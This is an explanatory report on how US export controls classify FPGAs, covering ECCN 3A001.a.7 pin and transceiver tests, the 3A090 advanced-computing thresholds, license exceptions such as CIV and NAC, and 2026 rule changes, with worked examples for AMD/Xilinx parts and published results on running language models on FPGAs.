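# FPGAs under US export controls on advanced computing: ECCN classifications and Xilinx/AMD sales to China

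## FPGAs and the older export entries that cover them

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the buyer configures after manufacture. Engineers use FPGAs in mobile-phone base stations, radar, laboratory instruments and network equipment, typically when a product needs custom hardware but sells too few units to justify its own chip. US law treats the larger ones as dual-use goods, meaning commercial products that also have military uses, and many of them need a license for export to China. In October 2022 the US government added separate limits on chips powerful enough for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and those limits also name FPGAs. This raises the question of whether a Chinese buyer who cannot get a restricted AI processor could configure FPGAs to do the same work. The older rules still determine the classification of many FPGAs, using criteria quite different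 from AI performance.

### What an FPGA contains

Most of an FPGA is a grid of small logic cells connected by programmable wiring. Each cell holds a lookup table, which is a tiny memory that can reproduce any logical function of a few inputs, and a register that stores the result until the next clock tick. A designer describes the circuit in code, software turns the code into a configuration file, and the chip loads the file when it powers up. Manufacturers also build in fixed multiplier blocks, which Xilinx calls DSP (digital signal processing) slices, because multiplication in ordinary logic cells wastes space. These blocks do the multiply-and-add arithmetic used in radio filters and neural networks.

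Data enters and leaves an FPGA through input/output pins and serial transceivers, and the main export entry for FPGAs depends on these two features. Input/output pins carry ordinary digital signals to and from the circuit board, and a "single-ended" pin carries one signal on one wire. Serial transceivers send and receive data one bit at a time but at far higher speed, in some current parts more than 30 billion bits a second (30 Gb/s) on each channel.

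A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual processor for AI, has a fixed circuit with thousands of arithmetic units, and software controls what they compute. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) also has a fixed circuit, designed for one job. An FPGA differs from both because its owner can change the circuit itself. The switches and spare wiring that make this possible take up area and slow the clock, so an FPGA does less arithmetic than a GPU or an ASIC with the same amount of silicon. However, its delays are short and predictable, and it can connect directly to almost any sensor or network link.

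Xilinx, founded in California in 1984, sold the first commercially successful FPGA and was the largest supplier for decades, ahead of Altera. The processor maker AMD completed its purchase of Xilinx in February 2022 and now sells the chips under its own name. The range includes the Spartan, Kintex and Virtex FPGAs; the Versal adaptive SoCs, which combine FPGA fabric with processors; and the RFSoCs, which combine it with fast converters between radio signals and digital data.

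### How an exporter classifies a chip

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern US exports of commercial and dual-use goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. An exporter starts by looking for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In the number 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and 001 for the entry. Any letters and numbers that follow, such as .a.7, identify a paragraph within the entry. An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry is designated EAR99, according to the official online text (eCFR, *The Commerce Control List*, August 2026 version).

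Each entry lists one or more reasons for control, and each reason corresponds to a column in a chart of countries. The reasons for 3A001 include national security and anti-terrorism. China has a mark in the national security column that applies to FPGAs, so exporting a 3A001 FPGA there requires a license. China has no mark in the general anti-terrorism column, so a chip that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism can usually be exported there without a license.

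The exporter then checks for a license exception, which permits shipment without an individual license under stated conditions. Many exceptions depend on country groups. Country Group B covers many destinations that BIS treats as lower risk, but not China. China is in both Group D:1, for countries of national security concern, and Group D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo. A sale can also need a license because the customer is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements, even if the chip could otherwise ship freely.

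### The two tests in 3A001.a.7

The current paragraph 3A001.a.7 covers "field programmable logic devices", a class that includes FPGAs and a few related chips. In the wording that eCFR reproduces, a device falls under the paragraph if it meets either of these tests:

- **3A001.a.7.a:** its maximum number of single-ended digital inputs/outputs is greater than 700.
- **3A001.a.7.b:** its aggregate one-way peak serial transceiver data rate is 500 Gb/s or greater.

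An FPGA meets the transceiver test if its aggregate rate is 500 Gb/s or more. The aggregate rate is the peak one-way rate of one transceiver multiplied by the number of transceivers on the FPGA. Sixteen transceivers at 32.75 Gb/s give 524 Gb/s, which meets the test. At 16.3 Gb/s, an FPGA needs 31 transceivers to meet it. The pin test covers FPGAs with more than 700 pins.

The less strict entry below this one, 3A991.d, covers programmable logic devices with between 200 and 700 single-ended inputs/outputs. BIS controls them for anti-terrorism reasons only. A chip with few pins can still fall under the stricter entry if its transceivers are fast enough. A chip with fewer than 200 pins and slow transceivers may be EAR99, unless another entry covers it. The law firm BCLP's *Exporting Under the EAR* notes that export filings for China must give the correct ECCN even when anti-terrorism is the only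 reason for control and no license is necessary.

The thresholds in 3A001.a.7 come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, not including China, that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that members set up the control lists in 1996 and revise them every year by consensus. Each government then writes the changes into its own law. The 2013 rule revised 28 entries on the US list, including 3A001. BIS says that keeping US controls consistent with those of other member states lets US companies compete on equal terms with firms in those countries.

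### What changed since 2001

Regulators once judged FPGAs by entirely different features. In the 2001 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Category 3*, part of the US control list, entry 3A001.a.7 covered any programmable logic device with more than 30,000 usable gates, a typical basic gate delay of less than 0.4 nanoseconds, or a toggle frequency above 133 MHz. (A gate is an elementary logic circuit with two inputs, and toggle frequency is how fast a circuit can switch back and forth.) The lower entry, then 3A991.c, began at 5,000 gates or 100 MHz.

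Those numbers all measure how much logic is inside the chip and how fast it switches, while the current ones measure how much data can move in and out of the chip. The current tests were in place, with the same thresholds, by December 2020, in a correction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020). That correction also removed "simple" programmable logic devices, the smallest kind, from the list of examples.

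None of these texts gives a reason for the switch, so any account of the motive is an inference. One likely reason is that the gate limit had become outdated. Large FPGAs now hold millions of logic cells, and a limit of 30,000 gates would catch nearly every FPGA on the market, including parts of no military interest. Gate counts were also manufacturers' estimates, while the number of pins and transceivers is listed on the data sheet. Bandwidth is also a fair guide to some of the uses that worry defense officials, such as radars with many antenna elements and receivers that cover a wide band of radio spectrum, because both have to bring a lot of data into one chip at once.

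The FPGA paragraph does not use a count of arithmetic operations in any of these versions, although the list already included a measure of computing performance. In the 2001 list from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a paragraph a few lines above the FPGA tests applied a "composite theoretical performance" threshold of 6,500 million operations a second to microprocessors. The list also had a paragraph, 3A001.a.9, for "neural network integrated circuits" with no performance threshold. That paragraph was still there in December 2020 and is now blank. BIS introduced a count of operations for FPGAs only with the advanced computing rules, whose main entry, 3A090, relies on a figure called total processing performance.

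### Why some FPGAs fall under other entries

An FPGA's temperature rating can also decide its code, as its pins and transceivers can. Under 3A001.a.2, an FPGA needs a license for China if its maker rates it for operation above 125 °C, below −55 °C, or across the whole range between those two temperatures, however few pins it has. Chips designed for civil cars and trains are exempt. This test has barely changed, while the one in a.7 changed completely. The same temperatures appear in 2001 and in the copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* archived in 2013. AMD's military grades meet the test, but its "extended" grade, which covers 0 to 100 °C, falls well short.

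A chip that converts analog signals to digital form and also stores or processes the result falls under 3A001.a.14 if it samples fast enough. For a 12-bit converter, the threshold is one billion samples a second. RFSoCs combine a full FPGA with converters that run at several billion samples a second, and a note in paragraph a.7 refers exporters of such combined chips to a.14. In December 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the US text, changing "perform" to "perform or are programmable to perform" in its description of circuits with both functions. The entry therefore covers an RFSoC even if it leaves the factory unconfigured.

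Many FPGAs contain circuits that encrypt or decrypt data, and some combine these circuits with general-purpose processors. Such chips can fall under 5A002, the entry for information security products. This entry has its own definitions, which exporters must check, along with a separate license exception, ENC. The exception can allow exports to commercial customers in China under conditions that depend on the product and the buyer.

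Space-grade parts can fall under 9A515, the entry for spacecraft and related items. Radiation damages ordinary chips in orbit, so manufacturers sell hardened versions. Under the eCFR text, certain radiation-hardened circuits fall under 9A515.d or 9A515.e when they are "specially designed" for defense articles, items on the military part of the Commerce list, or the spacecraft items in 9A515. Other hardened chips may fall under 3A001.a.1, which covers chips that can withstand specified radiation doses.

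An FPGA's classification can also depend on what its owner loads into it. Under 3A611.f, programmable logic devices "programmed for" items on the military part of the list take a military classification. Under another rule, which can loosen controls, a chip unalterably programmed for a specific function in other equipment takes the status of that equipment. An ordinary FPGA does not qualify, because the next owner can erase the configuration and load another.

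### Five parts and the features that decide their codes

Manufacturers publish ECCNs for many of their parts and often supply them on request. In *FPGA ECCN Request*, a thread on Altera's community forum, MTALBERT asked for the ECCN of an older Stratix IV chip, EP4SGX180KF40I3G. The reply was 3A001.a.7.a, which means the chip exceeds that entry's pin-count threshold.

The calculation for Xilinx chips can use the pin and transceiver counts that AMD's *UltraScale+ FPGA Product Selection Guide* lists for each package. The codes below for the three Kintex UltraScale+ chips come from applying the a.7 tests to those counts. AMD's own classifications could differ, for instance if encryption features bring a chip under 5A002.

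| Part | Single-ended pins | Aggregate one-way transceiver rate | Code | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratix IV EP4SGX180KF40I3G | More than 700 | Not needed | 3A001.a.7.a (published) | Pin count |
| Kintex KU15P, E1760 package | 668 | 32 × 16.3 + 24 × 32.75 = 1,308 Gb/s | 3A001.a.7.b (calculated) | Transceivers |
| Kintex KU5P, B676 package | 280 | 16 × 32.75 = 524 Gb/s | 3A001.a.7.b (calculated, at full speed) | Transceivers |
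| Kintex KU9P, E900 package | 304 | 28 × 16.3 = 456 Gb/s | 3A991.d (calculated) | Below both a.7 limits |
| Agilex 5 A5ED013AB23AE2V | Not needed | Not needed | 5A002 (published) | Encryption |

The KU15P and the KU9P come from the same product family, and neither has enough pins to be controlled under the pin test. The KU15P's fast transceivers put it in the entry that requires a license for export to China. The KU9P has 28 transceivers, more than the KU5P, but they are slower, so their combined data rate is about 44 Gb/s under the limit.

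The KU5P is harder to classify. Its sixteen transceivers must each run at 31.25 Gb/s or more for the chip to reach 500 Gb/s. AMD sells its chips in several speed grades, and a slower grade of the same silicon could fall under 3A991.d. Packaging raises a similar problem. A later edition of AMD's *UltraScale+ FPGA Product Selection Guide* includes a chip with sixteen transceivers at 32.75 Gb/s that AMD also offers in a smaller package with only twelve connected, for a total of 393 Gb/s. The regulation multiplies by the number of transceivers "on the FPGA", which does not make clear whether the four unconnected ones count.

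The transceiver test does not measure how much arithmetic a chip can do. Two chips in that later edition have 1,248 and 1,560 DSP slices. The larger has a quarter more multipliers, so it could do about a quarter more neural-network arithmetic at the same clock speed, but both have sixteen transceivers and score 524 Gb/s. The pin test does not measure arithmetic either. Because 3A001.a.7 measures connectivity, an exporter cannot tell from it whether a chip would be useful for AI.

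Customers cannot always see an FPGA's full export classification. In *FPGA A5ED013AB23AE2V Security Category*, Lancelot knew that Altera's Agilex 5 chip was classified as 5A002 and asked which branch of License Exception ENC applied. Altera's representative confirmed the code but could not name the branch. He wrote that the branch depends on a technical review of the chip's cryptography and is in a BIS classification record that the ordering database does not reproduce.

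### License exceptions and the end of CIV

Under the current eCFR text, two license exceptions in the 3A001 entry apply to a.7 chips, but only for shipments to countries in Group B, which does not include China. GBS allows shipments to these countries, and LVS allows low-value shipments, up to $5,000 for these chips. A third exception, for strategic trade with close allies, also excludes China. Some exceptions for special circumstances, such as shipments for US government use, remain available, but they do not cover ordinary sales. A supplier therefore needs a license to sell a KU15P to a Chinese telecoms company for civilian equipment.

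The 2001 list still made a.7 devices eligible for License Exception CIV ("civil end users"), which let exporters ship certain national security items to most civilian customers in Group D:1 for civilian purposes without prior review by BIS. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *RIP CIV! BIS to Remove License Exception CIV from the EAR* names China and Russia as the key export markets in that group.

BIS eliminated the exception effective June 29, 2020. *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020) attributes the decision to the growing integration of civilian and military technology in the countries concerned, which made it hard for sellers to know that goods ordered for civilian use would stay in civilian use. BIS said it had drawn on export data about existing CIV customers, published government strategies, and enforcement cases in which supposedly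 civilian buyers had diverted US goods to military users. It gave no figures for any of these, so the scale of the diversion cannot be judged from the rule alone.

The rule deleted the CIV line from hundreds of entries, including 3A001, and so ended any eligibility a.7 devices still had. It did not ban sales to China. Under CIV, the exporter decided whether a customer qualified, but since June 2020 the government has reviewed the transaction before the chip ships. BIS expected only a limited effect on physical shipments, partly because its licenses typically last four years and can cover future sales.

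Chips in 3A991.d never depended on CIV because they did not need a license for civilian customers in China. The change therefore widened the practical gap between chips on either side of the a.7 thresholds. The difference in transceiver speed between a KU9P and a KU15P now also determines whether the US government reviews a Chinese manufacturer's order.

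## What the advanced computing rules say about FPGAs

In October 2022, BIS began to control chips of every type by how much computing they can do. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 for the chips and entry 4A090 for the computers and boards that contain them. An FPGA can therefore need a license because of its computing power, even if it has too few pins and too little transceiver bandwidth for 3A001.a.7. The reason for control is regional stability, and at first the license requirement applied only to China. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, which means that its default was to refuse.

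### The October 2022 test

In its first form, 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two tests. The first applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and excluding traffic to volatile memory. The second required the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, to be at least 4,800. For example, a chip that performs 600 TOPS on 8-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800.

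The word "programmable" applied only to the transfer rate. A technical note had much the same effect for arithmetic performance, since it required exporters to assume that every processing element was working at once and to use the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Another note listed "field-programmable logic devices" and "adaptive processors" among the covered chips, along with GPUs and ASICs, so an exporter could not argue that programmable chips were outside the entry.

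The transfer test in 3A090 was much harder to meet than the one in 3A001.a.7. A byte is eight bits, and 3A090 counted both directions, so the older threshold of 500 Gb/s one way equals only 125 GB/s by 3A090's measure. The Kintex KU15P, which easily exceeds the older limit, moves about 327 GB/s through its transceivers.

The arithmetic test covered processors that execute instructions in one part and "primitive computational units" in another. The latter included multiply-accumulate units, such as an FPGA's DSP slices. For an adaptive SoC, which contains both, the exporter had to add the results together.

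Counting the operations was difficult. A computational unit with N inputs, including any stored weights, performed 2N − 1 operations each time it produced a result. Multiplying one input by one weight therefore counted as three operations, while datasheets normally count a multiplication and an addition as two. The definition also included "bitwise" operations, which an FPGA's lookup tables perform. If a chip had two million lookup tables and each performed a one-bit operation 500 million times a second, they would contribute 1,000 toward the limit of 4,800, not counting the chip's multipliers. One commenter objected that the wording could cover any kind of data processing, and another that industry had no consistent definition of an operation. In its October 2023 revision, BIS (2023) agreed that the calculation was ambiguous.

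### Boards and computers under 4A090

Data-center chips often come on accelerator cards, which plug into a server and carry the chip with its memory and power supply. Entry 4A090 covers computers, "electronic assemblies" and components containing a chip that meets 3A090, so the card needs a license if its chip does. One commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian products that contain a single such chip. BIS refused because sellers could then avoid the chip control by putting the chip in a larger product.

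However, 4A090 applies only to general-purpose computers and their parts. BIS does not include network security or DNA sequencing appliances in that category. It also said it had not intended the 2022 controls to cover telecommunications equipment or parts designed for it. A finished router can fall outside 4A090 even if it contains a powerful FPGA, although the encryption entries may still cover it. The same FPGA shipped on its own does not get this exclusion unless its maker designed it for telecommunications equipment.

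The performance thresholds in both entries apply to each chip separately. If a card carries four chips and each has half the performance that 3A090 requires, 4A090 does not cover the card. 4A003, an older entry for computers, combines the performance of several processors, but its formula counts 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, and AI chips mostly work with numbers of far fewer bits.

### The October 2023 thresholds

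The 2023 revision took effect on November 17 and removed the transfer-rate test from 3A090. BIS explained that it had learned of other chips that could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had controlled. It did not name the chips or attribute the problem to the transfer-rate test, but Nvidia's A800 is the most likely example. Nvidia made that GPU for China by cutting the transfer rate of its A100 from 600 to 400 GB/s without changing its arithmetic performance. BIS told one commenter that it had kept the transfer-rate parameter, but the parameter remained only in 3A991.p, a less restrictive entry that controls chips with at least 8 TOPS or 150 GB/s for anti-terrorism reasons.

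Two figures replaced the old tests. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so an exporter can usually calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised TOPS by the bit length. If the two numbers being multiplied have different bit lengths, the exporter uses the longer one. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The exporter must use the speed for ordinary "dense" data, even if the datasheet also lists a higher speed for data with many zeros, which some AI chips can skip.

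The second figure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that manufacturers use in advanced chips. A maker cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, flat transistors to the package, because that area does not count. The thresholds are:

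- **3A090.a:** a TPP of 4,800 or more; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b:** a TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92.

BIS added density thresholds to stop buyers from combining many small data-center chips to match one restricted chip. Suppose a data-center FPGA performs 250 TOPS on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. This is below 4,800, so its classification depends on die area. At 300 square millimetres, its density is 6.67 and it falls under 3A090.a. At 400, its density is 5.0 and it falls under 3A090.b. At 700, its density is 2.86 and it falls under neither paragraph, because its density is below 3.2 and its TPP is below 2,400.

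All three versions do the same amount of arithmetic. The density test tends to favor FPGAs, which do less arithmetic per unit of area than GPUs. Three of the 700-square-millimetre chips on one card would have a combined TPP of 6,000, and neither 3A090 nor 4A090 would cover the card. The density test limits the use of many small, dense chips but allows large, less dense ones.

A further exemption, in Note 2, covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centers. The 300-square-millimetre chip would fall outside 3A090 if its maker designed and marketed it only for mobile-phone base stations. The exemption is difficult to apply to FPGAs because manufacturers sell the same chip for many purposes. Since the condition is "designed or marketed", a brochure promoting a general-purpose FPGA for servers could disqualify it.

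### Measuring a chip with no fixed circuit

An FPGA does no arithmetic until someone configures it. One commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that programmable chips have no inherent ability to communicate or calculate. The commenter asked for a practical manual and suggested using measures from the existing entries for programmable devices, such as 3A001.a.7 and 3A991.d. BIS did not adopt those measures and replied that its rewrite of 3A090 addressed the comment. It had considered a guide, in consultation with its technical advisory committee, but decided to simplify the calculation instead.

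The rewritten rules explain much of how to calculate an FPGA's total processing performance (TPP). The exporter uses the theoretical peak, however the customer configures the chip, so an FPGA that will route network traffic has the same TPP as an identical one configured with multipliers. Only multiply-accumulate operations count, so the exporter can ignore the bitwise operations of the lookup tables. The notes also treat the highest performance in the manufacturer's manual or brochure as the peak, so the exporter can start from that figure.

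The calculation is less certain for an FPGA with no published peak. Engineers can build multipliers from lookup tables as well as from DSP slices, and a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of its bit length. About four times as many multipliers fit in the same logic at 4 bits as at 8 bits. Each operation counts for half as much, so the TPP from that logic roughly doubles. One-bit multipliers would raise it further. The notes require the "maximum value theoretically possible", which on a literal reading could mean a design that no customer would use. They do not specify whether multipliers built from lookup tables count. Where the manufacturer publishes a peak, that figure is the safest basis for a classification.

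### When an FPGA meets two entries

A large data-center FPGA can meet the criteria of both 3A001.a.7 and 3A090. In 2022, BIS dealt with such overlaps by extending the new license requirement to items "identified elsewhere" on the control list if they reached the 3A090 or 4A090 limits. Companies complained that this made it unclear which code to use. In 2023, BIS replaced that wording with new .z paragraphs in nine existing entries.

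Paragraph 3A001.z covers anything described in 3A001 that also meets the thresholds in 3A090, such as an FPGA with 524 Gb/s of transceiver bandwidth and a TPP of 5,000. An FPGA that meets both the encryption entry and 3A090 goes in 5A002.z.

The new code also removes some license exceptions. BIS excluded 5A002.z from License Exception ENC, so exporters cannot use that exception to ship a powerful FPGA with encryption features to a commercial customer in China. A chip that Note 2 exempts from 3A090 keeps its older classification, and any license requirement that comes with it, instead of moving to a .z paragraph.

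### How NAC works

The 2023 revision also created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). It lets an exporter ship certain chips to China without an individual license, provided that BIS has had a chance to object. Eligibility depends on the chip's performance and its intended market:

| Chip | Designed or marketed for data centers | Not designed or marketed for data centers |
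|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Individual license | NAC |
| TPP below 4,800, meets 3A090.a | Individual license | Outside 3A090 |
| TPP below 4,800, meets 3A090.b | NAC | Outside 3A090 |

To use license exception NAC, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies have 25 calendar days to review the notice. If they do not object, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship. Later shipments under the same order need no new notice. NAC is not available for military end uses or military buyers, and it does not override the Entity List. The eCFR text of August 2026 lists a companion exception, ACA, for destinations where no notice is needed.

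Under the wording of the 2023 rule, NAC can give a denser FPGA an easier route to China than a less dense one, because it covers items in 3A001.z but not those in 3A001.a.7. If all three chips in the invented example have 524 Gb/s of transceivers, the 400-square-millimetre version falls under 3A001.z through 3A090.b and can use NAC. The 700-square-millimetre version, which is not dense enough for 3A090, falls under 3A001.a.7 and needs an individual license. The practical advantage may be small, since BIS can still block a NAC shipment.

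### The presumption for advanced-node chips

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) addressed the risk that a customer might misdescribe a restricted chip to the foundry that makes it. Under the rule, a foundry or chip-packaging company that exports an advanced-node logic chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centers. The presumption broadly covers chips made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or later, including AMD's UltraScale+ and Versal families, even the models with a very low TPP.

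There were three ways to overcome the presumption. The first depends on the designer, which BIS can approve by name or treat as "authorized" if it meets certain criteria. According to Wilson Sonsini, the original rule required a designer to apply for approval to be treated as authorized after April 13, 2026, and this status then lasted 180 days. BIS (2026) later moved the April 13 date to December 31, 2026. An established US designer such as AMD can use this route, so the presumption mainly affects companies that BIS does not know well.

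The other two ways depend on packaging and transistor count. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a foundry that packages the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed countries can attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. An approved packaging company can also attest to the transistor count.

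A transistor count can overstate how useful an FPGA is for AI, because many of its transistors only switch the wiring. Xilinx sold the VU19P, which has 35 billion transistors, for testing the designs of other chips. A similar chip from an unapproved designer would exceed the 30 billion transistor limit even if its TPP were far below 1,600.

On November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gave designers in places where advanced chips need a license fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the available options now depend on where the designer, or its ultimate parent company, is based. The change makes it harder for a Chinese-owned company to order an advanced FPGA of its own design from a foreign foundry. It does not affect how BIS treats a finished AMD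 chip, and none of the amendments that Morrison Foerster lists alters the TPP or density thresholds.

### License policy and other changes in 2026

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports of 3A090 chips to China and Macau. The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, subject to further conditions. BIS set these limits with Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X GPUs in mind. Every FPGA AMD sells is well below the TPP limit.

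Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the new policy covers only shipments from the United States. Foundries in Asia make most advanced FPGAs, and a supplier that ships them to China from a warehouse outside the United States does not benefit. The policy also applies only to advanced computing items, so it does not cover FPGAs that need a license only because of their pins or transceivers.

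The license requirement for chips in 3A090, boards in 4A090 and the related .z items applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so they cannot avoid it by taking delivery abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in guidance from June 2026. BIS had first imposed the requirement in November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule had made its status unclear.

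That January 2025 rule extended the license requirement for chips in 3A090.a, and for products containing them, to the whole world, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule rescinded it. For an FPGA in 3A090.a, the rescission removes the worldwide requirement but leaves the one for China in place. BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies.

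The November rule also restricts remote use of advanced chips. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Exceeding that threshold would take more than 6,000 of the hypothetical FPGAs at 2,000 TPP each. The control applies to chips in 3A090 and the .z paragraphs, so it would cover the 300- and 400-square-millimetre versions but not the 700-square-millimetre one.

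## Engineering evidence on FPGAs as substitutes for restricted AI chips

When people call FPGAs a workaround for the AI chip limits, they could mean any of three arguments, and each needs different evidence:

- **The blank-chip claim:** an unconfigured FPGA has no fixed performance, so a performance limit cannot catch it.
- **The substitution claim:** a buyer could combine many FPGAs, each below the limits, to do the work of restricted GPUs.
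- **The prototyping claim:** the largest FPGAs let Chinese firms test designs for their own AI chips before paying a foundry to make them.

No prominent source appears to have made any of these claims about FPGAs in particular. The closest to the blank-chip claim is the comment to BIS that programmable chips have no inherent ability to calculate, which came from someone who wanted a workable way to measure them. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the think tank CSIS, makes the substitution argument about weaker chips in general. It argues that BIS underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of them, an approach it calls "radically inefficient, perhaps, but an effective workaround". The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* indirectly supports the prototyping claim. It reported in June 2026 that US pressure was pushing Chinese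 developers towards custom chips designed in China.

### How AMD's chips score

The wording of the rules contradicts the blank-chip claim, because TPP does not depend on how the customer configures the chip. The remaining practical question is whether real FPGAs score high enough for the limits to affect them.

AMD's Versal AI Core and AI Edge chips contain AI Engines, which are rows of small processors that customers can program with software but cannot rewire. For the VC1902, AMD Xilinx's *Versal ACAP AI Core Series Product Selection Guide* (2022) lists 133 TOPS from the AI Engines at 8 bits, 13.6 from the DSP slices and 29 from multipliers built in the reconfigurable logic. Xilinx (2021) gives similar totals for two AI Edge parts, and the *Versal ACAP AI Edge Series Product Selection Guide* gives the AI Engines' portion.

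*FlightLLM* (Dai, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives a peak performance of 25 TOPS for the Alveo U280, an accelerator card from the older UltraScale+ generation. The A100 figure below comes from *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), and the B200 figure comes from Nvidia's specifications. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which is among the most advanced restricted chips, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*.

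| Chip | Peak 8-bit TOPS | Share from fixed AI Engines | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at the highest published rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alveo U280 (UltraScale+) | 25 | None | 200 | 200 |
| Versal VE2302 (AI Edge) | 31 | 74% | 248 | At most 536 |
| Versal VC1902 (AI Core) | 176 | 76% | 1,405 | 1,621 |
| Versal VE2802 (AI Edge) | 228 | 89% | 1,824 | 3,573 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | Not applicable | 4,992 | 4,992 |
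| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | Not applicable | 36,000 | 36,000 |

The last column differs from the one before it because Versal chips do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits. The VE2802's AI Engines perform 405 TOPS when they multiply an 8-bit number by a 4-bit one, twice their rate for two 8-bit numbers. The BIS formula uses the bit length of the longer number, so the 405 TOPS are multiplied by 8 and contribute 3,240. An AMD solution brief labels the same peak "INT4 TOPS", and an exporter who relied on that label would multiply by 4 and count only 1,620.

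Once TPP reaches 1,600, the classification depends on die area, which AMD does not publish for these chips. At a TPP of 1,824, the VE2802 would meet 3A090.a with a die of 308 square millimetres or less, 3A090.b with a larger die of up to 570, and neither with a die above that. At a TPP of 3,573, it would meet one of the two paragraphs at any size a factory can print as a single die. The VC1902's TPP is below 1,600 at 8 bits but above it if the chip's reconfigurable logic runs at 4 bits, for which AMD publishes 112 TOPS. In that case, the chip would fall outside both paragraphs only if its die were larger than about 507 square millimetres.

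The Note 2 exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centers could also apply. It plausibly covers the AI Edge parts, which AMD aims at cars, robots and cameras. It is less likely to cover the VC1902, because the solution brief that advertises the chip's 133 TOPS also promotes easy connection to data-center equipment.

Reconfigurable logic and DSP slices can reach a TPP of 1,600 without AI Engines, but only in very large chips. The *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2022) lists up to 206 TOPS at 8 bits for the Premium series, which has no AI Engines. That gives a TPP of 1,648, and a die larger than 515 square millimetres would keep the chip outside 3A090. The chip has almost four times as many logic cells as the VC1902, so its die is very likely larger than that.

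FPGAs mostly stay under the limits because they do less arithmetic. Even the VE2802's highest score is a tenth of the B200's, and it would take 180 U280s to match one B200 on paper. The blank-chip claim has some support, since the VE2802's score nearly doubles with the choice of bit length, making its performance less fixed than a GPU's. That makes it harder for an exporter to choose a classification code, but it does little for a buyer who wants computing power.

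### Language models on FPGAs

Nearly all published tests of whether FPGAs can replace restricted AI chips concern inference, which means running a trained model. Most use a batch size of one, so the chip handles one request at a time. A request to a language model has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and in decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

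Dai and colleagues, mainly from Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Infinigence-AI, published their results in January 2024. They ran two models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and OPT, on one U280 at batch size one. To suit the FPGA, they removed some of each model's weights and compressed the rest to an average of 3.5 bits. The U280 finished requests 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as an Nvidia V100S GPU running 8-bit versions, and generated about six times as many tokens per joule.

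They also reported that a simulated VHK158, a newer Versal card, had 1.2 times the throughput of an A100. But in the same paper, an A100 with newer software and 4-bit weights generated 196.8 tokens a second on Llama 2, compared with 92.5 for the simulated VHK158.

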